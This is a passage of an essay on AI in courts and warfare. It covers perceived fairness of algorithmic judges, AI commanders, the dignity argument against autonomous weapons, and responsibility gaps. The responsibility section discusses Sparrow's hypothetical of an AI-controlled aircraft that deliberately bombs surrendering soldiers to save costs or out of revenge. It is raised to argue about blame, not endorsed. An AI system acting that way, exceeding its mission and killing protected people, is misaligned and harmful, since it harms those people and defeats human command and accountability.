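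*Woodson* supports the case for mercy, but it does not show that a person must exercise it. The Court condemned a penalty that ignored everything about the individual. A language model could read about the drinking and the threat and take both into account. Anyone using *Woodson* against such a system has to rely on the word "compassionate", and so needs the argument from emotion or the argument about who is entitled to forgive.

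Discretion to be merciful also leaves room for favouritism. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After controlling for many other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black. The Court upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence but acknowledged that a power to be lenient is also a power to discriminate. Justice Harry Blackmun voted to uphold North Carolina's mandatory death penalty law in 1976. By 1994 he had concluded that courts could not make death sentences consistent without giving up the attention to individuals that fairness also requires, and he stopped voting to uphold death sentences.

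*Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness*, an essay from a *Texas Law Review* symposium, argues that in-group bias makes it harder for people to recognise when mercy is warranted. It opens with the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that a desperate person's appeal for help transcends ethnic and communal boundaries. It contrasts this with a remark by a character in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go* that people who get a chance to choose will choose their "own kind".

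If so, role-reversibility may be part of the problem. A juror more easily thinks "that could have been me" when the defendant shares her accent, schooling or skin colour. That thought may therefore lead her to spare one young man but not another who is less like her. More varied juries would probably help, as they seem to with racial bias in convictions.

Defenders of mercy can answer that abolishing it would achieve equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. That is a good answer when mercy is merely haphazard, because a prisoner gains nothing when someone else loses a reprieve. It is less convincing when race decides who is spared, since the others then suffer discrimination as well as punishment. A court could also leave mercy to people and use software to look for patterns in who receives it.

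### Whether people think AI judges are fair

Lawyers often say people want their "day in court", and many assume this means a hearing before another person. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested that assumption on 1,710 Americans. Each participant read about John, a 25-year-old who loses a case. Depending on the version, he gets no refund for a $2,500 camera, no bail on a drugs charge, or the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker is either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could trace how the decision-maker reached the result.

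On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and a traceable decision by 0.31. A second study, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, gave similar results:

| Change to the bail procedure | Effect on fairness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human judge | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.29 |
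| Traceable instead of untraceable decision | +0.30 |

A hearing did not clearly help less when John had to speak to a computer, so participants did not seem to think being heard by a machine was pointless. But they had read that the hearing allowed the algorithm to evaluate his "credibility and emotions", which assumes a lot about what an algorithm can do.

Chen and colleagues found that an algorithm with both a hearing and a traceable decision scored about the same as a human judge with neither, so the two features together roughly offset the gap between human and algorithm. But a defendant in a robbery trial already gets a hearing, so an AI jury could not narrow that gap by offering one. It might gain something by explaining its verdict, but the traceable algorithm in the experiment used a flowchart that anyone could follow, and a large language model does not work like that.

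Chen and colleagues then tried to explain the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12%, and doubts about whether John felt able to make his arguments for 2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could shrink or even reverse where algorithms prove more accurate. Their analysis assumes that no hidden difference between participants influenced both their beliefs and their fairness ratings, and the researchers call this assumption strong and impossible to verify. If the four shares can be added, about 30% of the gap remains unexplained, and some of that could be simply a preference for human judges.

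The gap was 0.35 points in the camera case and 0.56 in the manslaughter case. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that people care more about having a human judge when more is at stake, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference. No scenario involved a jury, or a machine in place of one, deciding whether someone was guilty.

Other experiments have found a similar gap. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Beliefs about accuracy again explained part of the difference in fairness ratings. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two further experiments with 7,651 participants. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human made the final decision after consulting the algorithm's recommendation, even if the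 human hardly scrutinised it. Among Black liberals, the gap narrowed but did not disappear.

That result is a good reason not to treat perceived fairness as proof of legitimacy. If people are as satisfied with a judge who glances at a recommendation as with one who studies it, their satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone has checked the decision. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process acceptable to the public. An average can also hide a minority's doubts, which the majority's confidence does not resolve.

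Perceptions still matter because people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, according to research cited in the 2022 article, so a court that nobody trusted might have trouble getting people to comply. Trust may grow as people get used to AI, but that wouldn't make Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection any stronger or weaker. Even if all of a king's subjects thought his courts were fair, he would still be judging them under laws that nobody could enforce against him.

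## What commanders owe their soldiers and the enemy

Armies have something like role-reversibility, but over a career instead of within a single case. Nearly every general was once a lieutenant whom a superior could order into danger. An AI commander would never have been in that position. How much this matters depends on what commanders owe the people they send into danger. Commanders also owe something to the people they attack, and this raises a different objection to having no human in command.

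### Asking someone to risk death

Suppose a lieutenant orders Private Hall to cross an open field towards the ammunition store. Hall cannot tell whether the crossing is necessary, because the lieutenant knows things he doesn't and has no time to explain them. The army can punish him for refusing, but a soldier who obeys only from fear may do as little as he can get away with. The army therefore wants Hall to trust the lieutenant, which means believing that she knows her job and would not risk his life for something trivial. If she crosses the field with him, she gives him evidence of both, since few people risk their own lives on a plan they think is foolish.

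An AI commander could earn the part of this trust that depends on competence if units under its orders achieved as much as others and lost fewer soldiers. But soldiers could also trust it too much. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes software that some American units in Iraq used to pick the safest routes for convoys. It once recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using that road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, so the software had no recent attacks on record and ranked it among the safer ones. A careless human planner could have made the same mistake, and an analyst could fix it by counting trips as well as attacks, since a lack of attacks on an unused road doesn't show that it is safe. But a driver with six months in the area would probably have known why convoys avoided the road.

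An AI commander cannot share its soldiers' danger. It risks nothing when it sends Hall across the field, but neither does a human colonel who gives the order from a headquarters 500 miles away. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that armies have long had some members who were much safer than others, and have not required physical courage of them all. A drone operator in Arizona was safe from the enemy in Afghanistan only because that enemy had no long-range missiles. Biggar thinks that combat units need an especially intense loyalty because their members depend on one another to survive, and that people further back can serve the same cause without such intense loyalty. If he is right, shared danger matters for sergeants and lieutenants, but its absence is a poor reason to keep AI out of a distant headquarters.

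The colonel may still have crossed fields like this one when he was younger, and he may have to write to Hall's parents. Both give him reason not to waste Hall's life. But a system that put a heavy weight on casualties might be just as careful, so these reasons don't establish that a human commander would produce better outcomes. The constitutive argument is more promising. When the colonel orders Hall to risk death, he appeals to a duty that binds them both, and a machine has no such duty. Unlike the argument from shared danger, this one excludes the AI commander without also excluding the colonel. Hall may care more about which commander is more likely to bring him home alive.

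### Mission command and refusing orders

Many Western armies aspire to mission command, in which commanders state what they want to achieve and leave the method to their subordinates. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to seize a bridge by dawn so that the enemy cannot move ammunition out, but she finds the bridge destroyed and her radio jammed. She can decide to block the nearest ford instead only if she knows the reason for the order.

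*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who described this arrangement as a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to give her wide freedom in how to do it. Boyd thought the German version worked because of what the two sides did not need to say to each other. Biggar gives a British example from the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797, when Horatio Nelson disobeyed Admiral Jervis's orders but acted within their spirit. When another officer complained, Jervis reportedly agreed that Nelson had breached his orders and promised to forgive the officer too if he ever committed a similar breach.

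A language model could easily state an intent and, unlike a general, answer the lieutenant's questions about it at any hour. It is less clear that she could guess what the model had left unsaid. Officers who have trained together can often predict each other's wishes in situations they never discussed. That is difficult with a system whose advice may shift with the wording of a prompt, as the nuclear simulations suggested. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly argues that black-box systems give subordinates little basis for initiative. The lieutenant might learn a model's tendencies over time, as she would a new colonel's, but she would have to start again whenever the army replaced the model.

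An AI commander might also delegate too little. According to the same article, a seemingly complete picture of the battlefield may tempt senior officers to micromanage, and a system that could direct a thousand platoons at once would have even less need to delegate. On one account, Prussian generals developed mission command because armies had become too fast and too spread out for anyone to direct from the centre. If so, mission command partly makes up for the limits of generals, and a machine without those limits might need it less. But if the enemy jammed the radios, the machine would need it again, and lieutenants would have to act for a commander whose wishes they found hard to guess.

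Historians often credit the German army of the Second World War with practising mission command unusually well. Trust between commanders and soldiers can evidently serve a criminal war as well as a just one, so armies also need subordinates who will refuse criminal orders. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court allows following orders as a defence to a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Hall therefore has to refuse if the lieutenant tells him to shoot prisoners.

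Hall could refuse an AI commander's order too. He might find it easier, because he would not be letting down someone he knew, or harder, if experience had taught him that the system usually had more information than he did. A human officer often has more information too, but she risks prosecution alongside him, so she has a reason to think again when he objects.

The greater danger is an AI commander whose orders go straight to other machines, because then no person is in a position to refuse them. By contrast, Biggar cites Sparrow's observation that human drone pilots, who have little use for physical courage, can still show moral courage by rejecting an order that seems illegal or immoral. Engineers could try to build weapons that reject such orders, and these might refuse where a frightened conscript would give in. But a government that wanted the weapons to obey could change their software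 much faster than it could change the consciences of ten thousand conscripts.

### The duty to spare soldiers needless risk

Whatever else a commander owes Hall, she owes it to him not to risk his life for nothing. In a 2010 paper, Bradley Strawser, Purves's later co-author, made this duty the basis of an argument for drones:

1. A state and its officers should not expose their soldiers to lethal risks that a just mission does not require.
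2. For some missions, a drone can replace a piloted aircraft without a significant loss of capability.
3. So a state fighting a just war has a duty to use drones for those missions.

1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". Anyone who accepts guns and tanks has already accepted much of this distance. Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, makes a similar point about states. He thinks citizens who fight for their country should have every advantage at the least possible risk, so a ban on autonomous weapons would itself be a moral failure if it put more soldiers in danger.

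Protecting soldiers is probably the best moral reason for using machines in combat, and using them can help civilians too. In the Kosovo example from Gisel's expert meeting, flying low would kill two fewer civilians but endanger the pilot. An unmanned aircraft could fly low without anyone having to weigh a pilot's life against the lives of civilians. The philosopher Erich Riesen adds, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* on the Blog of the APA, that a robot can use a non-lethal weapon where doing so would be too dangerous for a soldier.

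However, Strawser's argument supports putting machines at the front, not in command. His drones have human pilots. He considered whether the same duty would require autonomous weapons, but concluded that the principled objections to them were strong enough to override it. Replacing the colonel in his distant headquarters with software would not take anyone out of danger. It would help Hall only if the software made better or faster decisions, which has to be shown separately.

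Riesen tries to extend the duty to people who make decisions by counting psychological and moral risks as well as lethal ones. Drone crews provide some evidence of the psychological risks. Pfaff reports that many operators quit in 2015, some because they were overworked and others because of the horrors they felt responsible for. One operator, Brandon Bryant, watched on a screen as a man took a long time to die after a strike in Afghanistan. Software that chose the targets would spare people like Bryant this kind of experience.

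Riesen counts guilt among the harms too. He thinks it better for many designers, testers and officials to share the blame for a wrongful death than for one young soldier to carry it all, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel a slight pain than for one to be in agony. This reasoning works for pain, but guilt can also be a correct response to what someone has done. Bryant's distress came from seeing a real death. If an army protected its crews by removing everyone who sees such deaths, it would also lose the people most likely to notice that a strike was wrong.

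Another worry is that leaders will start more wars if they expect fewer of their own soldiers to die. Pfaff replies, correctly, that the ease of using force does not make a particular use of it unjust, but he accepts that it is a reason for strict oversight. That oversight is especially important for Strawser's argument, which applies only to just wars, because governments nearly always believe their own wars are just.

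### The argument from respect

An enemy soldier cannot ask a commander to keep him out of danger, since she may lawfully try to kill him. According to the argument from respect, she owes him something all the same:

1. Killing an enemy in war is permissible only if someone recognises him as a person and could still decide to spare him.
2. A machine can neither recognise a person nor decide to spare one.
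3. So a weapon that makes the decision itself wrongs the person it kills, even if he is a lawful target.

The idea of recognition comes mainly from Sparrow, whose version Pfaff sets out in his essay for The Strategy Bridge. Following Immanuel Kant, Sparrow holds that people owe one another respect as persons, even in war. Anyone who kills must know that the act affects a person, and must have reasons that take account of what that person is owed. The two sides need not meet, and the enemy need not know that he is a target. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), go further and claim that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill means abandoning the concept of human dignity.

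The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that human judgment is part of what makes something a system of justice, so "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Many people would think it wrong to imprison someone on a machine's verdict, even a correct one. If so, Pfaff argues, it seems even more wrong to let a machine decide whether someone lives or dies. A human judge can discover during a trial that something nobody had listed in advance matters. Pfaff thinks an autonomous weapon might learn to identify reasons to harm someone, but would not look for reasons not to.

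He concedes that states owe their own citizens more than they owe foreigners, but says they must still not treat foreigners unjustly. As a test, he suggests that a state should not use autonomous weapons on enemy territory if it would not use them on its own. This test is useful for civilians. The comparison with a trial is weaker for enemy soldiers, because a court has to hear Smith's answer to the charge against him, while the soldier guarding the ammunition store is not accused of anything and would get no hearing from a human gunner either.

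### The power to decide otherwise

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, concentrate on the second half of the first premise. They object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that these could follow the laws of war better than people do. As Misselhorn also stressed, those laws permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but do not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that if every weapon used that permission to the full, war would become much more destructive but no less lawful. They also think that people on both sides need to believe that the outcome is still open. A target can hope to be spared by a human attacker, who may relent out of compassion or even on a whim.

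Whims seem a weak basis for dignity. A soldier who spares one man for no reason may kill the next for no reason, and a weapon with a random number generator would also leave the outcome open. The argument is stronger when the attacker has a reason to hold back. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns called such cases "it's lawful, but it's awful" moments. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that machines that imitated human restraint would weaken their legal argument. But they doubt that states will build such machines, and add that the restraint would still follow a script.

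Commanders can also hesitate to kill people they cannot see. An essay in the journal Sapir describes a case from September 2003, when Israeli intelligence learned that the leaders of Hamas were meeting in a three-storey apartment building in Gaza. A bomb big enough to topple the building would probably have killed them all, along with dozens of civilians. Avi Dichter, the head of the security service, thought the strike was justified. Moshe Yaalon, the chief of staff, opposed it, and Prime Minister Ariel Sharon called it off. Yaalon was thinking of an earlier attack that had killed more than a dozen non-combatants. He said that an action had to pass a "mirror test", meaning that he had to be able to look at himself at the end of the day. The Israelis instead fired a small missile at the top floor, but the meeting was on the ground floor and everyone escaped. The defence minister then ruled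 out using drones to hit the fleeing cars.

The essay suggests that an autonomous system might have decided no worse, but that nobody would have had to justify putting some values ahead of others. The case shows that distance need not prevent restraint, but also that restraint can be dangerous, since the men who escaped were leaders of a group that had repeatedly attacked buses and cafes. Yaalon and Dichter each cited a parent who had survived the Holocaust, but drew opposite lessons. A machine could have counted the civilians and remembered the earlier attack. It could not have taken Yaalon's test, and the two sides disagree about whether the people in the building needed him to take it or only needed him to stop the bomb.

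### Mines, hatred and the number of dead

The argument from respect may rule out far more than autonomous weapons. An artillery crew shelling a wood often doesn't know who is in it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, a prominent critic of the argument, adds the CAPTOR, a naval mine that launches a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at places where an enemy might be hiding. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that soldiers who fire without knowing who is there still understand what it means to kill, and that AI-enabled weapons select from a much wider range of targets than a mine does.

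Their reply works for the artillery crew but not for the mine. Whoever laid the mine may be asleep or dead when it goes off, so nobody can relent. If it is enough that the person who laid it understood beforehand what it would do, it should also be enough that a commander understands what an autonomous drone will do before she launches it. Otherwise, killing people with mines wrongs them too. Many critics would gladly accept that, but then their objection is not specific to AI. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the related point that critics have not agreed on any feature that is shared by all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always a violation of dignity. The philosopher Dieter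 Birnbacher has also doubted that these weapons threaten dignity in a way that manned ones do not.

People also often fail to recognise the enemy as human. Pfaff quotes an Air Force lieutenant who said of unmanned strikes in Iraq that "it's like a video game", though Bryant reacted very differently to similar work. Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never gives in to anger. Schwarz and Renic deny this, but their own evidence counts against the view that human involvement guarantees respect. They report that a person in one American targeting programme may have to approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each, hardly enough time to think of anyone as a person.

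If the first premise requires soldiers to actually recognise their targets, a great many lawful killings by human soldiers were impermissible. Defenders of the premise can reply that it requires only the capacity for recognition, which the lieutenant had, and that he did wrong by failing to use it. But it is hard to see what the target gains from a capacity that his killer never uses, so this version of the premise protects the enemy much less than the word "respect" suggests.

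Heller's main objection is that the argument could lead to more deaths. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2025) proposes allowing an autonomous weapon only where it would follow the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers, with the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Where they meet it, he sees no good reason to prefer human error to machine error, and asks of the difference, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" Schwarz and Renic answer that he is comparing real soldiers with imagined machines, and that actual systems work from poor data and serve armies that want more targets faster. Their answer is a good reason to doubt that weapons will meet Heller's standard, but not to reject the standard itself.

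Critics disagree about what to do if machines pass this test. Heyns (2017) would still forbid full autonomy, even if it could save many lives. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. Pfaff eventually supports using the machines. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum: if a policy sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages her, those who follow it act for her sake. A state that used more precise weapons could therefore show respect for the villagers, even though the weapons could not.

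Pfaff's condition, "never to her disadvantage", is hard to meet. Suppose human crews tend to kill people who run away, while machines make fewer mistakes but tend to kill farmers carrying long tools. Fewer villagers die overall, but the farmers are at greater risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the crucial moral question is whether such weapons redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. An army could satisfy Pfaff's condition by showing that the risk fell for every group in the village, which is harder than showing that total deaths fell.

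Counting enemy soldiers' deaths complicates the comparison further. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that critics who object only that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants will have no objection left once machines can. They prefer to base the case on dignity, which combatants have too. Suppose human forces would kill 100 enemy soldiers and ten villagers in a campaign, while machines that seldom missed and never relented would kill 140 soldiers and four villagers. The machines would spare six villagers but raise the total deaths from 110 to 144. They might also end the war sooner or take more prisoners, so the balance could go either way. But fewer civilian deaths would not answer an objection made on behalf of enemy soldiers, such as the man Orwell declined to shoot.

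The argument from respect is therefore too weak to rule out every autonomous weapon, but commanders may still be able to use it to judge when they should decide for themselves. A commander with a drone overhead and a day to decide can find out who is at the ammunition store and consider whether to let them live. If she leaves that decision to a machine, she gives up a chance to treat them as people. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile loses no such chance by leaving the decision to a machine, because there is nobody on board the missile.

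## Who answers for a verdict or an attack

Suppose a commander leaves the decision to a drone, and it kills four villagers who were carrying a table past the ammunition store. Asking who is responsible could mean three things. *Causal responsibility* covers whatever brought about the deaths, including the drone, its explosive and perhaps a smudge on its lens. *Legal liability* concerns who has to pay compensation or face punishment. A state may have to pay for deaths that were nobody's fault, much as an owner may have to pay when his dog bites someone. *Answerability* means being someone who, unlike the dog, can be asked for reasons and blamed, and who bears the decision as her own.

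A complete log of the drone's calculations might establish what caused the attack but not who is answerable for it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, warns against confusing traceability with accountability. The log could show that the software classified the table as a rocket launcher, but the villagers' families might still want to know who decided that this software was good enough to kill people.

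### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for robots they had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to try:

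1. An army fights justly only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because a weapon that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
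5. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He also thinks the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who killed them and why.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is a harder case, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that she would be just as responsible for an autonomous weapon if it were merely unreliable. But armies want these weapons because they are supposed to choose well, and he thinks that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame her. The machine could have its wages docked or be locked up, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if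 we would owe the machine something on finding that it was innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

The premise about the commander seems the weakest. If she knows that the aircraft may well bomb prisoners, she is reckless to send it. If thorough testing gave her every reason to think it would not, the bombing is more like a rare accident. Sparrow accepts that even a just war includes some deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

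He also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but cannot fully answer for them. This comparison may help his opponents. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The judges did not have to prove that he controlled what each child did, because using them was itself the crime. A law could similarly hold an officer responsible for deploying a weapon whose choices she could not foresee, though she might not be answerable for each death it caused.

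### Volunteers, institutions and existing gaps

One reply to Sparrow is that someone could agree in advance to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that an office-holder get social prestige in return for accepting responsibility for whatever the machine does. A US Defense Department principle, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, similarly requires that human beings "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of the department's AI, without specifying which human beings.

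An officer's consent makes it less unfair to hold her responsible, and she would have a strong reason to insist on proper testing. But consenting to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent of the crime. And if the dead soldiers' relatives asked why the aircraft dropped the bombs, the officer could only repeat whatever the investigators had found. The exchange therefore gives a better justification for holding her liable, or for requiring her to resign or apologise, than for blaming her.

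Another reply is to hold institutions responsible. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war that their autonomous weapons commit, even when no individual is guilty. This would compensate victims' families and give governments a reason to buy safer weapons. It would meet Sparrow's demand only if a state can also be answerable, which depends on what kinds of agent there are.

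Heller replies that similar gaps already exist. A soldier who destroys a bus because he mistakes it for a tank is not a war criminal, and neither is someone who fires a normally reliable missile that goes astray. Heller therefore thinks a gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one.

Whether machines widen the responsibility gap depends on how we measure it. If human crews wrongly kill civilians in 20 of every 1,000 strikes, someone might be to blame for five of those. Machines might do so in only eight, with nobody to blame for any of them. Switching to machines would then cut the number of wrongful strikes for which nobody answers from 15 to eight, but raise their share of all wrongful strikes from 75% to 100%, which is the kind of pattern Sparrow objects to. The villagers would have good reason to care more about the number than the share, since twelve fewer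 strikes would go wrong.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) doubts that anyone can make this comparison cleanly, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and most armies plan to combine people and machines, so the mistakes of each affect those of the other. She also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She cites an account by Hathaway and Khan of how everyone involved in a mistaken strike can feel innocent. The analyst thinks the commander forced him to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander thinks she acted on good information. Adding software gives both something else to blame. When Bo wrote, no court had prosecuted anyone for a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system.

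Keeping a person in charge does not necessarily close the gap either. Simpson's *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* starts from a 2016 match of the board game Go between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and the program AlphaGo. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would have had a one in 10,000 chance of making. The move baffled expert commentators, and one judge at first thought it was bad, but it probably won AlphaGo the game.

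Simpson expects military software to recommend equally strange plans, some of them brilliant. A commander who rejects such a plan can defend herself by the usual standards of her profession but may lose the battle. If she accepts it and her soldiers die, she can explain why she trusted the software but perhaps not why the plan was good. Simpson concludes that responsibility will spread to other people and that nobody will be fully to blame for some harms, even when a human gave the order. A human adviser with a good record can put a commander in a similar position, but she can question him, and he shares the blame.

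### Command responsibility

Lawyers looking for someone to answer for a machine's crime often turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors criminally responsible for some crimes of their subordinates. Suppose Private Hall shoots prisoners. As Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, the International Criminal Court's treaty sets three conditions for convicting his lieutenant:

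- She was his superior.
- She knew about the crime, or should have known.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Spadaro (2023) writes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that being a person's superior requires "effective control", the practical ability to prevent that person's crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities.

If Hall were a drone, some lawyers would still count it as a subordinate, since the lieutenant could give it a mission, restrict it to an area or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that officers make the same decisions about every weapon. The doctrine also requires that the subordinate has committed a crime, and a war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intending to attack civilians. Defenders of the analogy point out that a commander might still be responsible if a soldier had an excuse, such as mental illness.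 Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions for particular people, whereas no machine can ever have the required state of mind.

The duty to punish fits a drone even worse. The lieutenant can discipline Hall or hand him over to prosecutors, but she can only switch the drone off or ask for new software. Spadaro thinks this would hardly serve any of the usual aims of punishment. That seems too strong, because switching the drone off stops it from killing again, though few of the victims' families would regard that as justice.

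The knowledge condition is also hard to meet, because many commanders lack the expertise to foresee what a system will do. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australian officers must already exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI they did not build.

The lieutenant is still responsible for the people who operate the drone, and if she deliberately sends it to attack civilians, she commits a crime of her own. The case is harder when nobody intended the deaths or acted recklessly, because then, as Crootof notes, no individual is directly liable. Bo expects the law to rely more on failures to supervise and on risks that people should have foreseen. Such an offence would concern the officer's own conduct, so it would not require a guilty subordinate. This seems a better solution than treating the drone itself as a subordinate.

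### Who gets the blame and who feels responsible

*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) compares the doctrine with psychological evidence. In one experiment, Kneer and Christen presented Sparrow's case to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible. Those in Japan held the commander about equally responsible whether he sent a robot or a human pilot, and those in Germany and the United States held him more responsible if he sent the robot. But they still blamed him less than they blamed a human pilot who carried out the same attack.

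Caspar and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when they give or follow orders. Volunteers took turns as a commander, a subordinate and a victim, and the commander told the subordinate when to give the victim a painful shock. Participants estimated the time between an action and its result, which people perceive as shorter when they feel that the action is their own. By this measure, both commanders and subordinates felt less in control than people who acted alone. In a later experiment, brain areas associated with empathy were less active in people who chose the orders than in people who freely chose to give the shocks themselves. However, commanders rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave them to a person.

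A volunteer ordering a shock in a laboratory differs greatly from an officer ordering an air strike, and judging a short interval measures responsibility only indirectly. Oimann and Salatino also point out that people can be responsible without feeling it. Their example is General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military commission sentenced to death after the Second World War for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. He said he had not known of the crimes and could not control troops he had lost contact with. The continuing controversy over his sentence is about those claims and has little to do with how he felt.

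Oimann and Salatino conclude that the evidence does not rule out extending command responsibility to AI subordinates, but they recommend caution. Officers who learn that they get less blame for what a machine does may delegate to machines for that reason. But the blame that disappears when there is no pilot is not necessarily a loss. Oimann and Salatino cite Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who see no reason to assume that the total amount of blame must stay the same. When an earthquake destroys a bridge, for example, nobody has to take on the guilt that a saboteur would have had.

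### Duties and the agents who can have them

The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks robots cannot hold offices such as commander or juror in the first place. The argument of Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Rights and duties partly define a role in an institution, and many of these duties are moral.
2. To have a moral duty, one must be able to recognise moral considerations and act for their sake.
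3. Existing robots cannot do this.
4. So they cannot hold such roles, though they can perform tasks in the same institutions.

Miller thinks an army has authority over a soldier but only causal control over a robot, because the robot has no duty to obey. A robot also cannot justify its conduct to a superior. Similarly, a juror who decides by guessing breaks her oath, but a model that returns random verdicts is only defective. Miller would still say that robots could fill a simple position, such as moving furniture in a warehouse.

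Miller's support for the third premise is somewhat dated. Like Véliz, he expects machines to rely on stand-ins for what matters morally, such as treating anyone who has two legs and no weapon or particular uniform as an innocent civilian. This describes a simple classifier better than a language model. Miller would probably answer that a language model still does not recognise a civilian's innocence *as* a moral fact. That answer raises again the dispute between Véliz and Semler about whether such recognition requires feelings.

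Even if Miller is right, a legislature could create a new post with no duties and give its output the legal force of a verdict. His argument would show that whatever filled the post was not a juror, but it would not explain why a court needs jurors.

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, has a broader view of what can hold duties. *AI and the future of IR* (Erskine, 2024) distinguishes individual human beings, institutions and artificial agents. For her, a moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand the likely results of its actions, assess its own reasons and act on that assessment. She thinks states and some other organisations meet this standard without resembling a person in every way. Current AI systems do not, because they lack what she calls "reflexive autonomy", so they remain tools of the people and states that use them. She worries that people who mistake these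 tools for agents will misplace responsibility.

Her account strengthens the reply that institutions can answer for machines. The defence ministry that bought the drone decided how many errors to tolerate. The villagers' families can ask it why, and it can apologise, pay them and change its policy. But if a ministry can have duties without a mind like a person's, so could a machine, once it had certain capacities that developers may eventually build.

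### Jurors who need not explain themselves

Commanders can be made to explain their orders and can go to prison for them. Jurors usually don't have to explain their verdicts, and since Bushell's Case nobody may punish them for the verdicts they reach. Judges can punish jurors for misconduct. In 2012 the English High Court jailed a juror, Theodora Dallas, for six months for researching a defendant online. But the law does not punish a juror who obeys the rules and convicts an innocent man because she did not think hard enough.

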